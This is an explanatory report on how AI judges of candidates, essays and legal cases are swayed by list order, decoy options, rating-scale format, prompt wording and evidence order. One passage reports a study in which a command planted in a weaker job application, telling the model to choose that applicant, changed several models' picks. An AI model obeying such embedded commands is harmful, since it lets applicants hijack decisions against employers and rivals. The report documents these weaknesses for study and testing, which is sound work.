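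With the fourth form, the rubric, all four models reliably detected added qualifications. Their detection rate for missing qualifications ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Order mattered in the last two forms, which put several candidates in one prompt. In pairs, all four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it was listed second. Roy and colleagues report an increase of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two models that chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it was listed first. They do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

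Roy and colleagues conclude that, with these two models, a weaker résumé in second place was more likely to win than a stronger one in first, but that does not quite follow, because the models could also declare a tie. If a model chose the stronger résumé 45% of the time, the weaker one 35% and a tie 20%, the stronger résumé would still win more often. Their conclusion holds only if ties were uncommon. Even so, a strong applicant is worse off if the order turns a clear win into a tie.

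In the four-résumé test, the strongest résumé was still the most likely to be chosen overall, but its chances were highest when it was listed last and fell as it moved towards the top. This happened whether the résumés differed in required or preferred qualifications.

These results are hard to explain as tie-breaking. When scoring résumés one at a time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra both gave lower scores in all 14 jobs when three required qualifications were missing, so they could tell such résumés apart. A single missing requirement lowered the score in 11 of the 14 jobs for each model. When comparing résumés in pairs, the same two models often failed to choose the better one if it came first.

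All the résumés for a given job in the experiment were edits of a single baseline, so the models were comparing two documents that differed by only a few lines. Real applicants rarely look so alike. It might be easier for a model to separate Joan Pritchard from a rival with a different career, or harder, since the model would have to weigh different kinds of strengths.

### Does order matter only in close calls?

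Many researchers think that order matters mainly when the options are almost equal, and the most extreme recent figures come from nearly identical texts. Lech Mazur's LLM Position Bias Benchmark, announced on X in April 2026, gives a judge model two lightly edited versions of the same story, then swaps their order. The median model changed its choice in 45% of the pairs that the benchmark counts as decisive, and the worst, GPT-5.4, changed it in 66%. A judge choosing at random would change its choice in about 50%, so GPT-5.4's result reflects a bias towards one position as well as uncertainty.

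The benchmark tests stories, not applicants, so 66% can't be taken as the error rate for hiring. When Norman and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs in which one answer was objectively correct, its flip rate was 10.5%. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a model that is usually consistent when there is a right answer can clearly be erratic when the options barely differ.

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested five models on the same 7,609 Italian questions at different levels of difficulty. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, order hardly mattered for four of the models. Gemini 2, for example, was right 93.0% of the time when the correct answer came first and 91.3% when it came second. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger gap, at 94.0% and 84.6%.

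Without the passage, the gap grew for most of the models. Gemini 1.5 was right 76.5% of the time when the correct answer came first and 61.2% when it came second. Labruna and colleagues say the bias grew exponentially, but their difficulty levels have no numerical scale, so the results cannot show exponential growth. In their hardest version, neither answer was correct, and the models often failed to give a usable reply.

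Similar wording is a poor predictor of whether order will change the winner. Zarei and colleagues measured the similarity between paired summaries using a standard score with a maximum of 1. Pairs whose winner changed with the order averaged 0.876, and pairs with a stable winner averaged 0.868. Almost all the summaries were near-paraphrases, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference. Two candidates can also be described in similar words but differ greatly in merit.

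The judges' stable verdicts were almost always consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which each pair had the same winner in both orders. For any judge and layout, at most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, in which the judge preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. The judges seem to have had real preferences about some of the summaries and to have relied on position for others.

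A recent hiring experiment with clearer differences between candidates found a much smaller order effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) had three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) rank four job applicants, loan applicants or emergency patients at a time. The models always tied the candidates when their files differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood, but never gave them all the same rank when the files mixed four levels of quality.

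Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.18. That is like moving up one place in about one of every nine rankings. The effect was still at least as large as any effect of race that Vohra and Ravikiran measured in those rankings.

In the terms of Yin and colleagues' example, order decides the result whenever the bonus for position is larger than the gap between the candidates. The claim about close calls is therefore true in a sense, but it doesn't specify how wide a gap counts as close. For the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, the bonus seems to have been small compared with the differences between applicants. For two of the models that Roy and colleagues audited, it was often large enough to keep a candidate with more of the listed qualifications from winning clearly.

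Close calls also become more common as selection goes on. Joan Pritchard's hospital compares only its best four applicants, after using scores to remove the candidates who would have been easiest to separate from her. A test on the full pool of forty would therefore understate how much order affects the comparison that decides who gets an interview.

### Do people have the same bias?

No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, asks teachers to choose the better of two scripts. They chose the script on the left in 19,003,267 of the 37,264,475 decisions in its database (51%). The organisation also gave 398 comparisons of stories by ten-year-olds to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, 23% of the model's decisions changed when the scripts swapped places, and it favoured the second script.

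No More Marking concludes that human judges do not have a similar degree of bias, but the two figures measure different things. The 23% is the share of decisions that changed when the order was swapped, while the 51% is the share of wins that went to the left-hand script. If position alone gave 11% of decisions to the left script and 9% to the right, and the rest split evenly, the left would win 51% overall even though order had settled a fifth of the decisions.

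Because it covers millions of decisions, the human figure rules out a strong lean toward one position shared by most teachers, but not opposite leanings in different teachers or in the same teacher on different days. To compare people directly with Claude, No More Marking would have to show teachers the same pairs again in reverse order, preferably after they had forgotten them.

Order bias does more systematic harm to pupils when judges share it. If most judges favour the second script, a pupil whose work always appears first is disadvantaged every time, whereas the harm is closer to chance if judges favour different positions.

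### Why do studies disagree about first and last place?

The effect of order differs between models, even on the same material. In October 2026, *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three models on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. It counted 908 pairs as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the later summary both times in 794 of them and the earlier one both times in just one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 biased pairs, and it chose the later summary both times in 68 and the earlier one both times in 38. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also found that, among six judges choosing a score description from a rubric, some favoured the first description and others the last.

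A single model can also favour the first position on one task and the second on another. On pairs of long answers to general questions, Labruna and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B agreed with human raters 73.6% of the time when the raters' preferred answer came first and 56.3% when it came second. On pairs of arguments from an online debating forum, it picked the more persuasive argument 30.2% of the time when that argument came first and 82.3% when it came second. All five models they tested favoured the second argument. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned this preference from online discussions in which a later reply often answers and improves on an earlier one.

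The layout of the prompt can also reverse the direction of the preference. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tested, the judge favoured the summary next to the source article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was listed first, in both orders, for 52.3% of pairs, and whichever was listed second for 1.0%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. Testing only one layout would have missed this reversal. Zarei and colleagues tested only summaries, but in hiring the job description takes the place of the article, so moving it from the top of the prompt to the bottom might change which applicant benefits.

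Models seem to favour earlier options more when lists are longer. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' answers moved towards earlier positions as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly through the lists. The shift persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models were responding mainly to the order rather than to low numbers. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with lists of 15 résumés. ChatGLM3-6B, a small and old model, did well at finding the matching résumé when it came first, but the résumé's position severely biased the model's results.

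The quality of the candidates may also affect which position a model favours, as Yin and colleagues found. They suggest that a strong preference for the first candidate may mean both are good, and a preference for the later one may mean both are poor. Relying on this would be risky with other models. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, all four models favoured the second résumé, even though many of the résumés met every requirement of the job. An employer who interpreted that preference as a sign of quality could easily mistake two qualified people for two weak ones.

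None of this fully explains the clearest disagreement about hiring. The experiments by Roy and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran both listed four candidates, set the temperature to zero and used models from 2026, but one found an advantage for last place and the other for first. The experiments had no models in common, and they differed in how closely matched the candidates were and in what they measured. Roy and colleagues counted how often the strongest candidate won, while Vohra and Ravikiran averaged the ranks of everyone listed first. Running both sets of models on both sets of candidate files would show which of these differences matters.

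## Do rival candidates, rating scales and wording change the result?

A model's verdict can change depending on which other candidates are on the list, which grades the model can give, or how a résumé or instruction is worded. The evidence on overly generous ratings comes from recent models, but the main hiring study of rival candidates used models that are now obsolete.

### How a weaker rival can help a candidate

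Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and cares equally about clinical decision-making and patient care. Three people apply, with these years of experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

A has more experience than C in both areas, so the hospital has no reason to prefer C to A. B is harder to compare with C, because C has more experience of patient care than B. Adding C reveals nothing new about A or B, but it tends to make people more likely to choose A. Psychologists call this the decoy effect or attraction effect, and C is the decoy.

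Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, used this example and five other jobs to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the effect as:

P(model picks A from A, B and C) − P(model picks A from A and B)

A model with stable preferences would never score above zero, because adding C can make it choose A or B less often, but not A more often.

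The researchers averaged the results over every order of the candidates. They had GPT-4 choose 100 times per order at temperature 1, and read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly. The decoy raised A's share in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. GPT-4's exception was a mechanical engineering job in which one of the two qualifications was a degree. When the decoy had the same degree as A, the effect appeared there too.

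Adding an ineligible decoy, someone better than A but without a work permit, also tended to help A, though less consistently. With GPT-3.5, an ordinary decoy helped A only when the two were the same gender.

Valkanova and Yordanov then added a warning that explained the effect, gave an example and advised the model how to avoid it. On average, the warning made no significant difference, but with only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate one. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly increased it for the others.

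Decoys can get into a real candidate list by accident. The software might retrieve Joan Pritchard's application from two years ago along with her current one. The old application is worse in every respect than her new one, but perhaps not than her rival's. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could also add a decoy deliberately by sending a second, weaker CV under another name. Their candidates had only two qualifications each, though, which made them easier to compare than real résumés and made it unusually obvious when one was worse than another.

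### Do newer models respond to decoys?

Later studies found that added options change models' choices, but not always in the direction of the decoy effect. None of the studies described here repeated the hiring experiment on a current model.

In *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, Goel (2026) offered GPT-4o-mini 50 sets of subscriptions with and without a decoy. In one set, the decoy was a print-only subscription for $121, compared with $135 for print and online access. Goel reports a significant decoy effect, but the decoy always came third in the list, so its position may have contributed to the effect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch that found a decoy effect when AI agents chose products on a graphical interface.

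*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios. Adding a decoy, a portfolio that was strictly worse than another, shifted the odds between the original two. On an index where lower numbers mean larger shifts, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest shifts were in models with a severe bias towards certain positions or labels, so some of the shifts may have little to do with the decoys.

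In the most carefully controlled test, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found the opposite of the decoy effect. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, they made almost 300,000 requests to Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and returns a probability for each. They started with the right category and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third. Adding a category similar to the wrong one raised the odds of the right category over the wrong one by a factor of about 1.1, which would turn an even chance into about 52%. The new category seems to have taken probability from the one it resembled.

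This does not contradict the hiring result, because a similar category is not necessarily a worse one. But it makes the effect of Joan's old application harder to predict. The old application could make her new one look better by comparison, or it could draw some choices away from the new one.

An employer can avoid the problem by scoring each candidate alone, but the results may be less accurate. When Rajput and colleagues replaced the list with a separate yes-or-no question for each category, adding categories no longer affected the answers, but Jev chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

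In people, the effect seems to be much smaller outside the laboratory. Devine et al. (2025) looked for it in 3.6 million wine purchases at British grocery stores and found a change in preference of roughly 1%. The effect in models might shrink similarly when they evaluate full résumés.

The grades on a rating scale are also a list of options, and removing one can change how a model uses the rest. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. A model might give "very important" a probability of 84% when "not at all important" is on the list, but only 75% when it is removed, even though the model hardly ever chose the removed answer. An employer who deletes an unused bottom grade may therefore change how often the model gives the other grades.

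### Ratings that are nearly all good

Models often avoid the bottom of a rating scale even when the instructions require them to use it. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives on a scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". About 60% got the middle grade, "Meets Expectations".

The researchers then defined the grades by fifths, so that 20% of these chief executives belonged in each grade, from 1 for the worst fifth to 5 for the best. The model put one person (0.2%) in the bottom grade when it rated them one at a time, and four people (0.8%) when it rated them in groups of five.

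The model had only each person's name, company and the year, so it may have known too little to separate good managers from bad ones. Caution could explain why so many ratings were near the middle, but not why the average was 3.57 when the correct average was 3. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the high ratings come from the model's training on human writing about managers, which tends to be positive, but they did not test this.

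In their second study, GPT-5-mini wrote 200-word applications for three entry-level jobs, with each application meant to fall in a particular fifth of the quality range. A separate run of the model then rated them without being given the intended levels. On the ordinary scale it was lenient again, and gave most of the weakest applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five at a time on the scale defined by fifths, it gave each grade to about 20% of the applications.

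Grades can be evenly spread and still be wrong for individual applications. On the ordinary scale, the model's ratings were 0.75 grades away from the intended level on average when it saw one application at a time, and 0.51 when it saw five. On the scale defined by fifths, the error with five applications was 0.53. Seeing several applications together improved accuracy, while redefining the grades mainly changed how they were distributed. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, since the applications it judged reflected its own idea of a bad application.

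When a model rates applicants in groups of five, an applicant's grade can depend on the other four. About a third of random groups of five (0.8<sup>5</sup>) contain nobody from the bottom fifth of applicants. A model that gives someone in every group a 1 would treat at least one applicant in each of those groups unfairly.

Better evidence can remove the leniency altogether. Rilke and Sliwka's third study used data on workers who had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images. For each worker, the model saw the result for ten images, along with the average and spread for all workers. It then had to rate the worker from 0 to 100. Its ratings closely followed this line:

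rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct in the sample

A worker who got 30% correct would be rated about 36, which is closer to the overall average of 42.5. This also compresses the scores, but it is justified because ten images are weak evidence, and someone who does badly on them has probably done somewhat better on the other 90. The model's ratings nearly matched the best possible estimates from the same information. Human raters were less accurate, and they gave about 10 points more when they knew that the rating would decide the worker's bonus, while the model's ratings did not change.

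### What bunched scores do to a cut-off

When scores are close together, a small irrelevant change can move many people across a cut-off. Suppose the hospital interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and its forty applicants average 70. A change in the instructions adds two points to every score. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two more people get interviews when the standard deviation is 15 points, and about ten more when it is 3 points.

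Bunching makes rankings less reliable if it shrinks the real differences between candidates but leaves random variation and the effect of wording the same size. If all three shrank by half, the model would rank people as reliably as before.

Coarse scales also produce ties. If 60% of the hospital's applicants get a 3 out of 5, as the chief executives did, 24 people have the same score and no cut-off can separate them. In an extreme case from hiring, *You Are Rejected!* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate and seven other models recommended every candidate with reservations, so none of these models' verdicts could be used to choose between applicants.

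If a model inflates every score by the same amount, this matters less when the hospital interviews the top four candidates than when it interviews everyone who scores above 70. A fixed cut-off has to suit the particular model, and Roy and colleagues recommend setting it with a small pilot study for each type of job.

The format of the scale can also change the score. In tests described in Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, models rated the same text for sexism at an average of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 but 3.17 on a scale from A to E, so a cut-off of 3 would have produced opposite decisions. On the letter scale, A meant the most sexist, so the direction of the scale may have caused some of the difference. In another test, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored several criteria together.

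### Does telling the model to be strict help?

Telling a judge model to be strict can lower its scores and spread them out, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B rate explanations that four models had written for 400 texts. Adding three lines that told the judge to be harsh but fair lowered almost all the average scores and widened their spread.

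The stricter instructions lowered coherence scores unevenly. Explanations by a model called Command A fell from 4.89 to 4.50 out of 5, while GPT-OSS-120B's own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63 and went from third place to last. An employer who made the instructions stricter halfway through a recruitment round could change the ranking as well as the average. On relevance, almost every explanation scored 5 under both sets of instructions, so the stricter set didn't help distinguish between them.

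Overton's ordinary prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, so the test compared a strict prompt with a stricter one. It also had no human ratings to show which version was more accurate.

Human marks on university essays provide such a standard. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, June 2026) compared models' marks with human marks for 153 essays. The 27 prompts differed in their marking criteria, their information about how marks are usually distributed, and the method the model had to use to reach a mark. For Gemini 3 Flash, the level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variation in accuracy between prompts. For GPT-5.4, the method explained the most, at 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the method explained 32% and the information about the distribution 24%. These percentages are rough because they are based on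 only 27 prompts per model.

In that study, the closest thing to an instruction to grade strictly was a warning that models tend to bring scores closer to the average. The warning was part of the distribution information, which had a significant effect only for Claude.

At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.84 marks and the worst had 10.94. The worst was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have produced an error of 6.95. The best result came from Gemini and the worst from Claude, so the prompt alone does not explain the gap.

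### The same qualifications in different words

To study résumé style, Chen and Xiao created 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways: with bullet points, with repetitive summaries, in paragraphs, in polished AI prose, and with the jumbled layout that software can produce when extracting text from a file. They then checked whether the higher-scoring candidate in each pair stayed the same when both résumés changed style.

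| Method | Stronger candidate scored higher | Decisions that changed with style |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

BM25 and TF-IDF are older methods that score a document by the words it shares with a query, giving more weight to rare words. Chen and Xiao do not conclude that these methods are better at screening résumés. The rewritten résumés were designed to keep many of the exact phrases in the job criteria, so keyword methods were bound to give stable results. Real applicants use their own words, and if Joan wrote that she "closed the books each month", a keyword search for "month-end reporting" would find nothing. The keyword methods also gave the stronger candidate a higher score less than half the time.

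In their figures for the language models, Chen and Xiao count any change in the result, so a tie that becomes a narrow win counts as much as a full reversal. Some pairs were designed to be equally qualified, and a change between those candidates is less serious than one that puts a weaker candidate ahead.

However, the test could not detect a simple preference for polished writing, because both candidates in a pair always had the same style. If a model added five points for polish, both candidates would receive them. In a real competition, one applicant might use AI to polish a résumé while another does not, and those points could decide the result. The models tested were also small, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

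A single ambiguous phrase might also change a decision. Goel asked GPT-4o-mini whether to interview software engineers who had graduated either "higher than 78%" or "lower than 22%" of their class. The two descriptions are meant to be equivalent, but Goel reports that the wording significantly affected the decisions. However, the second phrase is easy to misread as a place near the bottom of the class, so the effect may have come from misreading rather than from negative wording.

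### Recommendations, deadlines and irrelevant remarks

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose between five applicants when one application includes a note that adds nothing to the applicant's listed qualifications, such as a recommendation or a deadline. The best applicant met all three criteria (education, experience and skills), and the others each met two. The researchers either added a note to a weaker applicant's application or rewrote the application to include one. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model chose the best applicant.

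| Addition to a weaker application | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from a chief executive | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Famous university or employer | −10.5 | +0.5 | −10.0 | +6.5 |
| Urgency or a competing offer | +6.5 | +7.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 |
| Irrelevant remark | −19.5 | −9.0 | −10.5 | −29.0 |
| Command to choose this applicant | −39.0 | +27.0 | −20.5 | −25.0 |

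The results for Gemini 3 Pro are the least certain. Before the researchers added anything, its success rate varied from 56.5% to 91.0% across their tests, a difference larger than most of the effects in the table.

The irrelevant remarks are the clearest evidence of a fault, because all four models chose the best applicant less often when these were included, even though they carried no information about the applicant. A command hidden in an application, such as an order to ignore everyone else, is also no evidence of merit and, if anything, should count against the applicant.

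A chief executive's recommendation is different because it would be evidence if it were genuine and the chief executive knew the applicant's work. The researchers invented these recommendations, but the models couldn't check that, so it was reasonable to give them some weight. A fall of 42 points suggests that Gemini 3 Pro gave them far too much, since the recommended applicant still did not meet one of the three criteria.

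The additions about famous universities and employers are harder to interpret. Education and experience were two of the three criteria, so a false claim of a degree from MIT could appear to supply what the weaker applicant lacked. A model that believed the claim might have been judging correctly on the information it had.

Notes about urgency did not help the weaker applicants. One note mentioned a competing offer from Google and asked for a decision within 24 hours. Others offered an immediate start or a salary 20% below the market rate, which might well matter to an employer but do not make someone better qualified. All four models chose the best applicant slightly more often when a rival had one of these notes. Tang and colleagues do not explain why. The models may have treated the notes as pressure, or the notes may have drawn attention to what the weaker applicant lacked.

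Tang and colleagues found that claims of popularity had a strong effect in other tasks, though they did not test them in hiring. Labels such as "Best Seller" cut every model's success rate in a shopping task by at least 18.5 points. When the models chose between research papers, claims such as thousands of stars on the software site GitHub cut the success rate by 8 to 25.5 points. Popularity can be a sign of quality, but a seller can also make it up.

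People seem to be less swayed by such cues. MIT Media Lab researchers ran over 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 models and found that order, ratings, prices and persuasive messages largely determined the models' choices, while people were far less sensitive to them. Prices and ratings are useful to shoppers, so a model that reacts to them more than people do isn't necessarily making a mistake. Reacting to the stated purpose of a purchase isn't necessarily a mistake either. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose premium products much more often when the purchase was a special treat than when it was a normal one, which may be what the customer wanted.

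A warning worked better against these notes than Valkanova and Yordanov's warning did against decoys. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to check claims of authority and ignore irrelevant details, the loss from a chief executive's recommendation shrank from 8.5 points to 2. But Padolsey found that telling models to avoid position bias could increase it, so an employer would need to test any such warning.

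The notes had an effect mainly when the candidates were closely matched. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose the best applicant 85% of the time when the weaker applicants missed one criterion, but adding an irrelevant remark lowered this to 71.5%. When the weaker applicants missed two criteria, it chose the best applicant 98.5% of the time with or without the remark.

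## Does the order of evidence or an interim judgement change the final score?

A model that scores one candidate alone still reads the documents about that candidate in some order. Joan Pritchard's reference, which mentions late reports, might come before or after her résumé. Most of the evidence on whether this order matters comes from criminal cases, because the material for and against a defendant is easy to separate and present in either order.

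Probability theory implies that the order of evidence shouldn't change the final judgement. Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, then hears one piece of evidence that triples the odds of guilt and another that halves them. The odds end up at 3 to 2, or 60%, in either order. This is still true when one piece of evidence affects how much the other is worth, as long as the juror allows for that. An opinion stated halfway through adds no evidence, so it shouldn't change the result either.

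### Six criminal cases in two orders

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested for both effects in GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), using simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, in either order. The model rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) and had to reply with only the number.

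In about half the trials, the model gave only a final rating. In the rest, it also gave an interim rating after the first part, and that rating stayed in the conversation. Each model completed 720 trials with each of four system prompts (standing instructions that come before the material). Every trial was a new conversation.

The human figures come from *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), in which Wojciechowski, White and colleagues gave the same cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. The table shows the average final rating, with the models using the ordinary system prompt.

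| Order of evidence | Interim rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt first, innocence last | No | 3.54 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Guilt first, innocence last | Yes | 4.24 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| Innocence first, guilt last | No | 4.77 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| Innocence first, guilt last | Yes | 6.04 | 5.35 | 5.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, a recency effect. Averaged over trials with and without an interim rating, the difference in ratings between the two orders was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2.

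The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers drew a case at random for each trial, so each row contains a slightly different mix of cases, and some defendants looked much guiltier than others. GPT-5.2 still showed an order effect after the statistical analysis accounted for the differences between cases.

Bessis and colleagues repeated the test at a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1 and found that the average ratings at the two settings were almost perfectly correlated (0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2). This is only weak evidence that GPT-5.2's order effect persists at the lower temperature, because its ratings varied so much from case to case that the correlation would be close to 1 even if the small effect of order had disappeared.

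Wojciechowski and colleagues found no evidence that legal professionals were less prone to the order effect than lay people. However, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and some groups were small, so legal professionals and lay people may still differ.

Bessis and colleagues compared the ratings with one another, not with the courts' verdicts, so their results can't show which order led to more accurate ratings or whether GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-4o.

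### What the interim rating changed

When people gave an interim rating, their final rating moved further in the direction of the evidence they read last. It was 0.54 points lower when the evidence of innocence came last and 0.39 points higher when the evidence of guilt did. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias. Earlier researchers had predicted it from a model that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics. In that model, answering a question changes a person's state of mind as well as reporting it.

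GPT-4o's final rating rose in both orders, by 0.70 points when the evidence of innocence came last and by 1.27 points when the evidence of guilt did. GPT-5.2's rating hardly changed when the evidence of innocence came last, and rose by 0.33 points when the evidence of guilt did.

Bessis and colleagues call GPT-4o's pattern a "measurement bias" and treat it as different from the bias in people. But the averages suggest that GPT-4o had the same bias as people, plus a general rise of about one point. An interim rating widened the gap between the two orders from 1.23 to 1.80 points for GPT-4o, from 0.23 to 0.60 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.84 to 1.77 for people. When Bessis and colleagues analysed both models and people together, they found no reliable difference in how much the gap widened.

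With the same evidence, the combined effect shifted GPT-4o's average rating from 3.54 under one procedure to 6.04 under another, moving it from the innocent half of the scale to the guilty half.

Bessis and colleagues suggest anchoring on the interim rating as one explanation. This could explain why the final rating rose when the evidence of guilt came first, since the interim rating was presumably high. But the final rating rose even more when the evidence of innocence came first, where the interim rating should have been low and pulled it down. Anchoring may still play a part, but it can't explain the whole pattern unless GPT-4o gave high ratings after reading only the case for innocence.

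Being asked an extra question might also change the final rating, whatever the model answers. To test this, Bessis and colleagues propose replacing the interim rating with a neutral question unrelated to guilt. If the final rating still changed, the cause would be the extra step rather than the early judgement of guilt.

### Three other system prompts

The ordinary system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant and gave it much the same instructions as the human participants. Bessis and colleagues also tried three alternatives, hoping to reduce the biases. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

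| System prompt | Effect of order in GPT-4o | Effect of order in GPT-5.2 | Effect of interim rating in GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | No reliable change | No reliable change | 0.16 points larger |
| Careful reasoning | 0.32 points smaller | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Ready to justify | No reliable change | 0.39 points larger | 0.23 points larger |

None of the prompts eliminated the order effect in either model, and none reliably changed the effect of an interim rating on GPT-4o. The only improvement came from the careful-reasoning prompt, which reduced the order effect in GPT-4o but not in GPT-5.2. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled its order effect. With the careful-reasoning prompt, the average effect of the interim rating on GPT-5.2 stayed about the same, but the pattern became more like the human one, with lower ratings when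 the evidence of innocence came last and higher ratings when the evidence of guilt did.

The instruction to reason carefully had little chance to work, because the model still had to reply with only a number. Bessis and colleagues avoided prompts that make a model write out its reasoning, because the written steps could act as interim judgements. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a judge that writes an analysis before giving a score.

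### Does it matter when the question comes?

In people, the order effect can depend on how often they give an opinion. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces each of prosecution and defence evidence. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence came last. The other group gave an estimate only after each set of four, and the order made no significant difference.

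The first group's estimates were roughly consistent with how strong they thought each piece of evidence was. Since the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in either order, the order had probably changed how strong the evidence seemed to them.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The average was 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Recency may therefore come from judging the later evidence piece by piece. But each order had fewer than 50 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

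The two human studies are hard to reconcile. In Qiao and Lagnado's study, the people who judged each set of evidence as a whole still gave one interim judgement, between the prosecution and the defence. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked for a rating at the same point, and it strengthened the recency effect. Their participants included many lawyers and read six cases. Qiao and Lagnado used a single case and also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent. Those extra questions may have made people weigh the evidence more evenly.

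Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether the timing of a question affects models as it affects people. Many models diverged from the human pattern, and the timing produced opposite biases in models and people. An employer therefore can't assume that a rating schedule designed for human reviewers will suit a model. However, an interim rating widened the gap between the two orders in both GPT models, as it did in people.

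Where the question appears in a prompt also matters, even when the model answers only once. On multiple-choice tests, Ok and Lee (2026) found that models scored over 14 percentage points higher when a passage came before the question and answer options than when it came after them. These models process text in one direction, so they cannot use a passage to interpret options they have already read.

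### Are newer models more biased or less?

Cekinmez and colleagues also found stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 could be an exception to that general trend, since Bessis and colleagues compared only one older model and one newer one from the same company.

The choice of cases may have favoured GPT-5.2. Its ratings depended more on the case than GPT-4o's did, which suggests that the cases were more clear-cut for it. As with pairs of candidates, order might matter more when the evidence is closely balanced. A newer model could therefore show little order bias on these six cases but more on harder ones.

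A newer model that has to answer immediately might show more position bias than an older one that has time to reason. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), an October study of question answering in five languages, found that models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, were almost immune to position bias.

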